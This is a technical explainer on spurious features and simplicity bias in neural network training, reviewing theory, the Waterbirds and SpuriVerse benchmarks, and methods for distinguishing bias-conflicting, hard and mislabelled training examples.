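Fazla and Hashemi give a condition for the order of learning. Let *β*₍c₎ be the strength of the core feature, *β*₍s₎ the strength of the spurious one and *a* the share of bias-aligned examples. At the start of training, the network's evidence from each feature grows at these rates:

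- core feature: *β*₍c₎ / 2
- spurious feature: *β*₍s₎ · (2*a* − 1) / 2

The factor ½ is the force of an example when the network is guessing evenly. The factor 2*a* − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones, *a* − (1 − *a*), because conflicting examples cancel an equal number of aligned ones. The network therefore learns the spurious feature faster if

*β*₍s₎ · (2*a* − 1) > *β*₍c₎

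Suppose the spurious feature has strength 2 and the core feature has strength 1. The two rates add on an aligned example, but on a conflicting example the spurious rate counts against the right label.

| Share of aligned examples, *a* | *β*₍s₎ · (2*a* − 1) | Progress on aligned examples | Progress on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

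At *a* = 0.95, the product exceeds 1 and the loss on conflicting examples rises from the first step. At *a* = 0.70, the core feature grows faster, and the loss on conflicting examples falls from the start. It falls only a ninth as fast as the loss on aligned examples, so the conflicting examples would still count as harder under a score based on early loss.

In this model, a spurious feature comes first only if it is stronger than the core feature, even when it matches the label perfectly, because 2*a* − 1 is never more than 1. With the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, the background would have to be about 1.11 times as strong as the bird to come first.

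The condition rests on strong assumptions. The network must be infinitely wide, and its outputs must average zero before training. Its output must be the sum of two separate parts, one that processes only the core feature and one that processes only the spurious feature. In the basic version, each feature also has the same strength in every example. Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers only an initial period of training, of unspecified length, so it can't establish which feature the network relies on at the end.

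Fazla and Hashemi define strength only by its role in their equations, so nobody can measure the strength of a lake and a gull beforehand and predict what a ResNet will do.

They test the condition on a toy dataset with a linear model and two inputs, one for each feature, scaled by the numbers they call strengths. They report that the loss on conflicting examples changes behaviour where the condition predicts, but the algebra gives a different boundary. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles both the gradient of its weight and the effect of that weight on the output, so the strength in the theorem's sense quadruples. With inputs scaled by 2 and 1 and *a* = 0.70, the relevant product is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the loss should rise at first, although the condition as they apply it gives 0.8. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the toy test supports it less clearly than they suggest.

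A more general version lets each example have its own strengths. Whether the loss on a conflicting example rises then depends on the example as well as the dataset. The loss may fall from the start on a sharp image of a pelican in front of a few pale trees, but rise on a blurred image of a merganser in dense forest. Both images belong to the group of waterbirds on land, so which members of a conflicting group the network learns early can depend on how hard they are.

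Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, tested it on three versions of images of landbirds on land: the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The outputs for the background alone settled much faster than those for the bird alone. This fits the theory, although it covers only one group in one dataset.

### How extreme simplicity bias can be

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found cases where a network learned the simple feature but never went on to learn the complex one.

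Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of cuts a classifier needs to separate two classes along a line. If one class lies to the left of a point and the other to the right, one cut is enough. If the classes occupy five alternating bands, four cuts are needed. Each example in their dataset consisted of 50 numbers. One of these numbers separated the classes with a single cut, and each of the other 49 required four. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

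Shuffling a number between examples breaks its connection to the label, which shows whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the single-cut number reduced the network's ranking of examples to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex numbers had no effect on the ranking. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers, and the network's outputs barely changed. When the single-cut number was left out of the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex numbers and reached 100% accuracy. The original networks therefore had the capacity and the data to learn the complex numbers, but no gradient that made them do so.

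The pattern also appeared in images when Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above each photograph of a car and a one above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% when given only the photographs.

In these tests, the simple feature predicted every training label correctly. In another experiment, it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. Small networks with one or two hidden layers still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Tuning the learning rate and other settings didn't help.

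Those networks had training accuracies of 98% to nearly 100%. The only feature they used could predict 95% of the labels, so they must have fitted most of the remaining training examples individually. This is some of the clearest evidence for the memorisation step, although Shah and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that simplicity bias can lower accuracy even without a change of distribution.

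It is less clear how much of this carries over to natural data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple, and nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a natural feature such as a lake. *Complexity Matters* varied complexity directly, using features computed from lists of 1s and −1s. A simpler spurious feature delayed the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. As the correlation grew stronger, the delay stayed small up to a threshold and then increased sharply, roughly as Fazla and Hashemi's condition would suggest.

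Those networks received new examples throughout training. The spurious feature delayed their learning of the core feature, but they eventually learned it perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. When the dataset was limited, the delay led to worse final performance.

*Complexity Matters* also found that the stages can overlap. When the features had a layered structure, with simple parts that helped the network learn more complex ones, the network learned parts of the core and spurious features at the same time. This overlap is a problem for methods that look for bias-conflicting examples among early errors. The networks also kept the spurious feature in separate neurons after learning the core one, which helps to explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

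### The XOR theorem

The proofs by Pezeshki and colleagues and by Fazla and Hashemi treat networks as nearly linear in their weights. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid that simplification by studying one small task in full.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network must combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share *λ* of examples. The remaining numbers are random noise.

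The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers with two-class cross-entropy, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. Earlier work showed that such a network can learn XOR from about *d* examples, times some power of log *d*, if there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this many examples is not enough when the shortcut is present. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to zero on conflicting ones. If the initial weights are very small, the same result holds even with far more data.

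The proof follows the weights through training:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps to predict the label.
2. The weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pair then both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets an extra push at each step that is larger by a factor of roughly √*d*. It soon determines nearly every prediction.
3. In the long last phase, the network is so confident on aligned examples that they provide little gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

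During the last phase, each step changes the shortcut weight by an amount proportional to

(weight) · (1 − *λ* − confidence on aligned examples)

With *λ* = 0.05, growth stops at 95% confidence, the same balance point as in the example with 1,000 photographs.

The full theorem requires *λ* to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer, so that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare. Waterbirds has a fixed 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations with *d* = 100 and an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit. When *λ* was large enough in the simulations, several units picked up XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut. In the calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate

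2*λ*(1 − *λ*) · log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

This is about 0.28 for 5% conflicting examples and 0.09 for 1%, so the network would need about three times as long to learn XOR in the second case. In this model, a few conflicting examples can be enough if training lasts long enough. But every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise them. On a fixed training set, memorising the conflicting examples may remove the remaining gradient before the core feature has grown.

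### Measuring reliance in a trained model

The most common measure of this reliance is worst-group accuracy, along with how far it falls below average accuracy. This gap depends on the training procedure as well as the data. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network had a gap of 37 points. Fazla and Hashemi trained the same architecture with extra weight for the smaller class and got 98.0% on average and 81.2% on the worst group, a gap of 17 points. On a dataset of city and country cars with matching backgrounds, their network got 83.3% on average and 66.0% on the worst group.

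A low worst-group accuracy shows that the model fails on a group, but not why. If the photographs of waterbirds on land were also the blurriest, a network that ignored backgrounds would do badly on them too. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires knowing the spurious feature in advance and labelling it in the test set.

Dharmasiri and colleagues instead measure the correlation in the data. For each label *y* and value *s* of the spurious feature, they compute P(*s* | *y*) / P(*s*), the ratio from the Waterbirds table. They call the largest ratio in a dataset its bias level. For Waterbirds it is about 3.7, the ratio for waterbirds on water.

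Bias levels are hard to compare between datasets because they also depend on class balance. If Waterbirds had equal numbers of both kinds of bird and the same 95% rule, half the images would show water and the bias level would be 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Even a perfect correlation would give only 2. The bias level also does not determine what a model will do. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on selected parts of ten datasets, a lower bias level did not reliably lead to higher worst-group accuracy.

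Intervention tests come closest to measuring reliance, because they change the suspected feature and record how the model's output changes. Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature between examples, while Fazla and Hashemi removed either the bird or the background from pictures of birds. Another method is to make a counterfactual example, such as the same pelican on a lake instead of in a forest, and check whether the model's answer changes.

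Shuffling works best when a researcher shuffles each feature separately and compares the results. If accuracy falls to chance when they shuffle the background but stays the same when they shuffle the birds, the model relies on the background alone. Accuracy can miss weaker reliance, because a network that uses both features may give the same answer after a shuffle but with much less confidence. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the raw outputs too.

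Changing an image can introduce new problems. A bird cut out and placed on an empty background is unlike anything in the training set, so the emptiness itself may cause an unusual output. Replacing one natural background with another avoids this, but the bird must remain equally visible. A brown grouse that is obvious on a lake may be hard to find on a forest floor, and a drop in accuracy would then be partly because the new image is harder.

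### Intervention tests for vision-language models

Nobody has a list of groups or of suspicious features for a model trained on a large part of the web. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore worked backwards from the errors of vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

Yang and colleagues began with four existing sets of multiple-choice questions, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 11,225 wrong answers out of 55,911. They used GPT-4o to pick out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human annotators accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the question is about the weather. For each of the 194 questions, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They retained a question if at least one of three models was 30 percentage points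 less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 patterns, each with one original image and ten synthetic images that contain the misleading feature.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the original images, accuracy ranged from 15.3% to 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because the originals include only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and GPT-4o tied for the lowest score. The synthetic images are a somewhat fairer test. o4-mini scored highest on them, at 51.5%, followed by o3 at 50.0%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, these two scored 82.0% and 85.5%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems.

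The comparison with ordinary questions can't measure how much harm the misleading feature does, because the questions also differ. The images with and without the feature are properly matched, but the same images were used to select the patterns, and ten images per condition is a small sample. A model that is right half the time with or without the feature would still show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such independent models would do so about 35% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 64% of the 194 candidates passed, but some of the 124 selected patterns may be false positives.

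Some patterns also look more like hard examples than spurious correlations. The largest category (37% of the patterns) consists of questions about one part of a scene when something else dominates it, such as one about a person sitting in a corner while another jumps in the middle. Removing the jumping person makes the question easier, but that doesn't show that jumping people and wrong answers went together in the training data, which Yang and colleagues did not examine.

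Yang and colleagues next tried to reduce the reliance. Asking models to reason step by step helped only in some cases. A prompt that warned of spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small new dataset, had a larger effect. The team fine-tuned two open models on some of the patterns and tested them on others.

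| Fine-tuned on | Llama 11B: unseen patterns | Llama 11B: ordinary questions | Qwen 7B: unseen patterns | Qwen 7B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the misleading feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| The synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

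The synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on patterns the models had not seen. They also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but somewhat reduced the gain on unseen patterns.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene, and that ordinary performance suffers because it depends on shortcuts. Another explanation is that the models learned to reject the answer suggested by the most striking feature, since that answer is wrong in every synthetic training image. This would help on new patterns of the same kind and hurt on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. The models would then have replaced the old spurious features with a new one. Testing them on images where the most striking feature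 suggests the right answer could distinguish the two explanations.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions may also be avoidable. Qwen gained ten points from fine-tuning on the original images and did no worse on ordinary questions. But the held-out set contained only about 25 originals per run, so that gain amounts to two or three questions.

### Are the standard benchmarks valid?

Yang and colleagues object that datasets such as Waterbirds are contrived. They say each has one narrow task and one or a few spurious features chosen in advance, and that researchers then solve a problem the skewed training set created. *Complexity Matters* adds that these datasets are built ad hoc, which makes it hard to justify how complex the spurious feature is compared with the core one. According to the theory, a model's reliance on the spurious feature depends on that feature's strength or simplicity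 relative to the core one, so a result from one dataset may not apply to another where the two features compare differently.

Standard difficulty scores often seem to miss bias-conflicting examples. When Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked Waterbirds examples by forgetting events, the average precision for finding bias-conflicting ones was 23.9%, against 4.7% for a random order. On MetaShift, a dataset of natural photographs, the same method gave 35.9%, barely better than the 30.4% for a random order.

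Remedies don't transfer reliably from one dataset to another either. In a comparison by Fazla and Hashemi, a method that trains on the worst group's loss reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, ten points above class-balanced training. On coloured handwritten digits, it was only two points better, 58.7% against 56.6%. The exact differences are uncertain because some of these figures come from other papers with different settings. Even so, a ranking based on Waterbirds alone would clearly have been misleading.

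*Complexity Matters* found that Waterbirds and similar datasets produced learning curves like those of its own artificial features, whose complexity it could control exactly. This supports the benchmarks, because it suggests that the general process of learning is the same even if the size of the effect varies. SpuriVerse answers a different part of the objection by starting from natural photographs and general questions, but it has to generate synthetic images to check its patterns, and it can't trace those patterns to the training data.

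The artificial construction of Waterbirds also makes clean interventions possible. Each image is a bird pasted onto a background, so researchers can remove the bird or put it on any other background and know exactly what has changed. In a natural photograph of a merganser among trees, the trees shade the bird, so no one can remove the forest without altering how visible the merganser is.

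## Telling hard examples from bias-conflicting ones

Replacing the background helps only if an engineer already suspects that the model relies on it. Often the engineer has only a list of training images with high loss. That list may include the sharp photo of the pelican in the bamboo forest, but it may also include a blurred grebe, the only phalarope in the dataset, or a gull mislabelled as a "landbird".

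### Why they look alike

In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) point out that mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples are both minorities that contradict what the model has learned from the majority. The growth rates in Fazla and Hashemi's model give some idea of how similar the two kinds of example are.

If the bird has strength 1 and 95% of backgrounds are aligned, the bird contributes 0.5. The background contributes 0.9 at strength 2 and about 0.23 at strength 0.5. A bird that is too blurred to recognise, or is the only one of its kind, contributes roughly nothing. In the illustrative totals below, a positive value means that the network moves towards the given label.

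| Training image | Strong background | Weak background |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Blurred grebe, or the lone phalarope, on a lake | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Sharp pelican in a bamboo forest | −0.4 | 0.28 |
| Blurred merganser among trees | −0.9 | −0.23 |
| Gull on the ocean, labelled "landbird" | −1.4 | −0.73 |
| Gull in front of a forest, labelled "landbird" | 0.4 | −0.28 |

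When the background is a strong cue, a list of early errors includes the mislabelled gull on the ocean along with the pelican and the merganser. When the background is a weak cue, the blurred grebe and the sharp pelican have almost the same early loss, so a score based on that loss can't distinguish them.

Dharmasiri and colleagues measured how well difficulty scores pick out bias-conflicting examples in real datasets. They ranked the training examples by score and computed the average precision. For each bias-conflicting example, this measure takes the share of bias-conflicting examples among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of bias-conflicting examples in the dataset.

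Forgetting events scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order, so the score is informative, but about three in four of the images it ranks highly are bias-aligned. On UrbanCars-C, which shows city and country cars next to objects such as fire hydrants or cows, forgetting reached 13.8% against 5.0%. EL2N and prediction entropy clearly beat chance on all five datasets in the main comparison.

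Other difficulty scores ignore the training history. A pretrained network turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the distance from that embedding to the average of its class or to the nearest cluster centre. On three of the datasets, distance to the class average gave these average precisions:

| Dataset | Random order | Distance to class average | The same after fine-tuning the embeddings |
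|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars-C | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift | 30.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| CivilComments | 38.2% | 37.3% | 45.8% |

CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that these scores carry almost no information about bias on real-world data, even after fine-tuning. That fits most of the table, but the last figure is 7.6 points above chance, a bigger margin than the 5.5 points for forgetting on MetaShift. The results are probably weak because the distance measures how unusual the whole example is. A picture of a city car beside a cow, for example, can look ordinary and still be bias-conflicting.

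### Clusters in early predictions

Several methods look for bias-conflicting examples in data without group labels. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, train a network for one or two epochs and then cluster its outputs separately within each class. They call the method SPARE. Their theory says that early in training, the outputs for aligned and conflicting examples of a class differ by an amount proportional to

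2 · (strength of the spurious feature) · (*K* − *k*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *K* the size of the aligned group and *k* the size of the conflicting one. With 1,000 photographs, half of each bird and 95% of them aligned, (*K* − *k*)/*n* is (475 − 25)/1,000 = 0.45. A background of strength 2 then gives a difference of 1.8, the distance between the gull on the ocean and the pelican in the table. The bird's contribution cancels out because it is the same for every image in the class. The two groups can therefore form separate clusters even when the network already classifies both correctly, if the noise is small compared with the difference.

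The theorem assumes that all examples in a class share one core feature and differ only in the spurious feature and random noise, so it doesn't cover rare birds or wrong labels. The illustrative totals suggest how SPARE would treat them. Among the images labelled "landbird", the mislabelled gull on the ocean has a total of −1.4, even lower than the −0.4 of the real landbirds on water, so it would probably join their cluster or form a small one of its own. The lone phalarope at 0.9 is closer to the ordinary waterbirds at 1.4 than to the pelican, so SPARE would leave it with the majority. But if the background is weak, the phalarope and the pelican may share a cluster. In data with no spurious feature, the clusters might separate easy birds from hard ones.

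On Waterbirds, sampling the smaller clusters more often raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%. Balancing the true groups gave only 86.3%, so accuracy after retraining does not directly measure how well the clusters match the groups. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the exact epoch by comparing the clusters with group labels on validation data.

They used no such labels to cluster Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection of photographs without a known spurious feature. In the clusters from a few early epochs, they noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to check the result. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples, and three other methods had found between 78.8% and 85.4%. After retraining, accuracy on the minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the reported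 accuracies for these frogs are multiples of 1/26, so the test set may have contained only 26 of them. If so, the retrained network classified just three more photographs correctly.

### Influence on the model's own prediction

Jung and colleagues adapt a standard detector of wrong labels, called self-influence. It estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the example were left out of training:

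self-influence ≈ *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*

The vector *g* is the gradient of the loss on that example, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with a single weight, the formula reduces to *g*²/*H*, which is large when the example has a large gradient and the rest of the data hardly constrains the weight. Like the memorisation score, self-influence is high when other examples don't lead the model to the given label.

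Self-influence worked badly when applied directly to biased datasets. Jung and colleagues selected as many top-scoring examples as there were bias-conflicting ones, and in most cases fewer than 25% of those selected were bias-conflicting. They explain that a gull in a desert shares its beak and feathers with other gulls, so a fully trained network can partly predict its label even if that gull is left out of the training data. They therefore compute the score after only five epochs, before the network has learned much about features such as beaks. They also train with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that gives more weight to examples the network already fits well and so makes it rely even more on the spurious feature.

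These changes raised precision from 31.9% to 92.1% on handwritten digits whose colour conflicted with the label in 0.5% of cases. On photographs where the spurious feature was an artificial corruption such as fog or snow, precision rose from 20.2% to 50.5% when 2% of examples were conflicting, but fell from 63.3% to 38.3% when 0.5% were.

The adapted score should still flag many wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy was designed for data with label noise, and it reduces the influence of hard-to-fit examples on training, whether their labels are right or wrong. The published precision figures come from datasets without added label errors. A rare bird on its usual background would usually not be flagged, because the background already keeps its loss low.

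To make the selection more reliable, Jung and colleagues keep only examples that score among the top 100 in their class in each of three separate runs. On the corrupted photographs with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples, this raised precision from 13.3% to 45.6%. On Waterbirds, 64.3% of the selected images were bias-conflicting. Requiring agreement between runs filters out images that score highly by chance, but it may not remove a mislabelled gull, because the label is wrong in every run.

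### Sensitivity after convergence

At the end of training, Kumar blurs every training image enough to destroy fine detail but leave coarse shapes and colours, and flags each image on which the network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images in each bias-conflicting group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

The aligned groups still supplied 293 of the 462 flagged images because they are so much larger. Sampling the flagged images more often in a second round of training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels. These results come from one dataset and one run, and Kumar did not test other strengths of blur.

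He attributes the changed answers to memorisation, in which case the test should also flag rare and mislabelled images. But the answers may change because blurring crudely removes the core feature, erasing most of a bird and leaving most of a forest. A network that had properly learned to recognise pelicans, but also used backgrounds, might change its answer on the blurred pelican too. In that case, the test would flag a mislabelled gull on the ocean, since the network would answer "waterbird" from the blurred background. It would miss a phalarope on a lake, because the network would still answer correctly from the lake.

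Kumar argues that false alarms, which put extra weight on correctly classified aligned images, do little harm. That argument doesn't apply to images with wrong labels, which is one reason methods that reweight a set of errors can fail on noisy data.

### Disagreement and coherence

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) scores the difficulty of an image using ten networks trained from different random starts. It averages their predicted probabilities at each epoch, computes the entropy of that average, and takes the mean entropy over all epochs. The score is high if the networks disagree or are unsure, and low if they all confidently give the same answer. It needs no labels, but the images must be held out from training.

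Şimşek and colleagues inspected small photographs from ten classes and found that those with high scores tended to lack clear features of their class, such as a plane's wings or tail. Misclassified images with low scores, on which the networks confidently agreed, tended to have a wrong label or a background typical of another class, such as a plane over the sea. Disagreement between networks can therefore help separate unclear images from bias-conflicting ones, but it does not separate bias-conflicting images from mislabeled ones. Even the first separation is imperfect, because the researchers saw misleading backgrounds at all score levels.

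Looking at errors in groups helps with the wrong labels. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) first train a model with very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the model towards a simple rule. They set the strength of this penalty to the value at which the probabilities of the correct labels vary most within each class. Then they cluster the held-out images of each class by the simple model's outputs and by embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Finally, a person looks at the clusters with the lowest accuracy.

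If a cluster consists of planes on water, the person can easily see what its images have in common. Randomly mislabelled images should not form such a cluster, because their content has nothing in common. Images of a rare kind, such as phalaropes, might form one because they look alike in any setting, but the person could easily see that they share the bird rather than the scenery.

Yenamandra and colleagues also built three versions of a dataset of natural photographs, in which 75%, 90% or 95% of the images with a given context belonged to the matching class. The accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting images widened as the correlation strengthened. We would expect this if the context misled the model, but a stronger correlation also left fewer conflicting images to learn from. A cleaner experiment would keep the conflicting images fixed and vary only the number of aligned ones.

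### Swapping the suspected feature

The most direct test of a suspected spurious feature is to make counterfactual examples from the images that the model gets wrong. If the background caused the error, moving the sharp pelican to a lake should correct it. If the network still predicts "landbird", the cause must be something else. In a very simple case, coloured digits, Yang and colleagues found that the network's output in the first two epochs depended almost entirely on the colour.

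The swap needs a control, because pasting the bird into any new picture may change the answer. The control is to paste the pelican into a different forest. If the new forest corrects the error as often as the lake does, the problem was something particular to the old picture, such as bamboo canes that hid the bird's bill.

A changed answer does not show that the bird was easy to classify. If the blurred merganser is moved from trees to a lake, the model will probably also change its answer to "waterbird", because it can use the lake as a cue when the bird is too blurred to identify.

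Wrong labels can also make the results of a background swap misleading. If someone moves the mislabelled gull from the ocean to a forest, a network that relies on backgrounds classifies it as a landbird, which matches the wrong label. The gull then looks like a bias-conflicting image that the swap has corrected. People should therefore check the labels of the misclassified images before swapping the backgrounds. Second-split forgetting can help them choose which labels to check first, although it can also pick out images with unusual backgrounds.

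### Balancing the groups and retraining

If a correlation in the training data causes the errors, a network trained on data without that correlation should do better on the weak group. Results from Dharmasiri and colleagues can be used to check this on ten datasets. For each, they trained one model on a random 40% of the data and another on a selection of the same size, with group sizes as equal as possible.

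The balanced selection raised worst-group accuracy on seven of the ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 83.3% on Waterbirds, and from 16.8% to 50.4% on UrbanCars-A, which has several spurious features at once. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.0% on CivilComments, from 60.5% to 57.6% on the sentence pairs with negation words, and from 44.0% to 40.0% on a dataset of objects in various contexts. The known correlation may not be the main cause of the worst group's errors in those three, although differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

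A balanced selection usually contains more images of the small groups than a random one, so an improvement can also come from those extra images. To rule this out, one can keep the same images of the weak group in both training sets and remove only images of other groups. If accuracy on the weak group still rises, extra images of that group can't be the reason.

The choice of images within each group also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared small, group-balanced selections of images from Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the hardest images in each group led to similar or lower worst-group accuracy. A balancing test should therefore use randomly chosen images. Otherwise, a failure to close the gap may be due to the hard images rather than to the birds in general.

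Even with sampling based on the true groups, Kumar's model classified landbirds on land 11 points more accurately than waterbirds on land. The remaining gap could mean that these waterbirds are harder to classify or that the training set has too few of them. It has only 56, and showing them more often does not add new birds.

### Training on each subset alone

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, provide a way to measure how much harder one part of the data is than another. They divide the data into subsets that each contain all the labels, such as photographs from richer and poorer households. They make the subsets the same size and, where possible, give them the same mix of labels, so that knowing which subset an example belongs to doesn't help predict its label.

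For two subsets A and B, they compare two differences in test accuracy:

- estimated disparity = (accuracy on A after training only on A) − (accuracy on B after training only on B)
- observed disparity = (accuracy on A − accuracy on B) after training on both together

The amplification factor is

*k* = observed disparity / estimated disparity

If networks trained separately reach 90% on A and 80% on B, the estimated disparity is 10 points. If a joint network reaches 90% and 78%, the observed disparity is 12 points and *k* is 1.2. A value above 1 means that joint training widens the difference. Bell and Sagun attribute the widening to simplicity bias, which in their view leads a network to favour whatever part of the data is easy to learn.

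Bell and Sagun first tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs grouped into broad classes. A ResNet-18 could separate flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly, but had much more trouble separating medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They combined the two pairs into one task by giving one class from each pair the first label and the other class the second. The joint network eventually classified all its training images correctly. On new images, the gap in accuracy between the two pairs was wider than after separate training, mostly because accuracy on the hard pair was lower. The joint network had seen more images in total, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. The same pattern appeared on pictures of clothing and handwritten letters.

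To estimate *k*, they repeated the experiment with 30 random combinations of class pairs and fitted a line to the results. For ResNet-18, *k* was 1.19 ± 0.12. For LeNet, a much smaller and older network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04, so joint training narrowed the gap. LeNet was not very accurate overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that the simpler models may have been too weak to do well on any subset. If the ±0.12 is a standard error, ResNet-18's *k* is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1.

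For ResNet-18, the factor dropped to almost 1 in wider networks. During training, it peaked at about 1.2 and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early can leave a larger gap. Weight decay had almost no effect.

A penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the input pushed the factor below 1 at every setting Bell and Sagun tried, from those meant to favour simple functions to those meant to favour complex ones. This fits poorly with their suggestion that the penalty may offset simplicity bias.

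The ranking of class pairs by difficulty differed between models, as Kwok and colleagues found for single examples. For ResNet-18, the distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. One therefore has to run the test with the model that will be used.

Bell and Sagun next applied the method to FairFace, a set of portraits that annotators labeled with perceived race, age and gender. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to sort faces into nine age ranges, with equal numbers of faces and the same age distribution for each perceived race. The joint network was still least accurate on faces annotated as Black, and the accuracy gap between these faces and the other subsets was larger than after separate training in all comparisons but one. For faces annotated as white, the differences were always smaller than after separate training.

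On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and each of the other three quarters. This result is harder to interpret because the mix of objects differed between income groups and the classifier used features from a pretrained network.

These experiments rule out the common explanations of unequal numbers and a correlation between subset and label, but they don't rule out spurious features within a subset. For example, if poor lighting were correlated with a certain age range in only one part of FairFace, a network could rely on the lighting there, and the resulting difference in accuracy would be counted as a difference in difficulty. Bell and Sagun cite earlier research that attributes unequal accuracy on balanced data to hidden correlations of this kind.

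They then tried two ways to reduce the gap on FairFace. Adding all the available faces annotated as Black, about 1.6 times as many as before, reduced the gap to every other subset. Showing the original faces twice as often also helped, but less. The difference makes sense if part of the difficulty comes from a lack of variety, because only new faces add variety.

However, an improvement after adding data doesn't show why the network was making errors. More photographs of waterbirds on land would help if those birds were hard to recognize, but they would also help if the network was relying on the background, because they would weaken the correlation between bird type and background.

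The method needs a small change for Waterbirds. The group "waterbirds on land" contains only one label, so a network trained on it alone could answer "waterbird" every time. The method should instead compare all the birds on land with all the birds on water, using equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds in each set. Every image in a set then has the same type of background, so the background type cannot predict the label.

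### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 training photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and 95% of each kind have the usual background. That gives 4,750 waterbirds on water and 250 on land, and 4,750 landbirds on land and 250 on water. Her network correctly classifies 97% of new waterbirds on water but only 62% of those on land, a gap of 35 points. All these numbers are invented.

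She starts with 100 misclassified test images of waterbirds on land and asks birdwatchers to name the birds without seeing the labels. Five labels turn out to be wrong, and the birdwatchers can't identify another 15 birds. The other 80 images are clear, so label noise and blur can't explain most of the errors.

She then moves the 80 clear birds onto water backgrounds, and the network gets 60 right. It gets only 8 right when she moves them onto other land backgrounds instead. The difference of 52 shows that the network relies on the background in many of these pictures.

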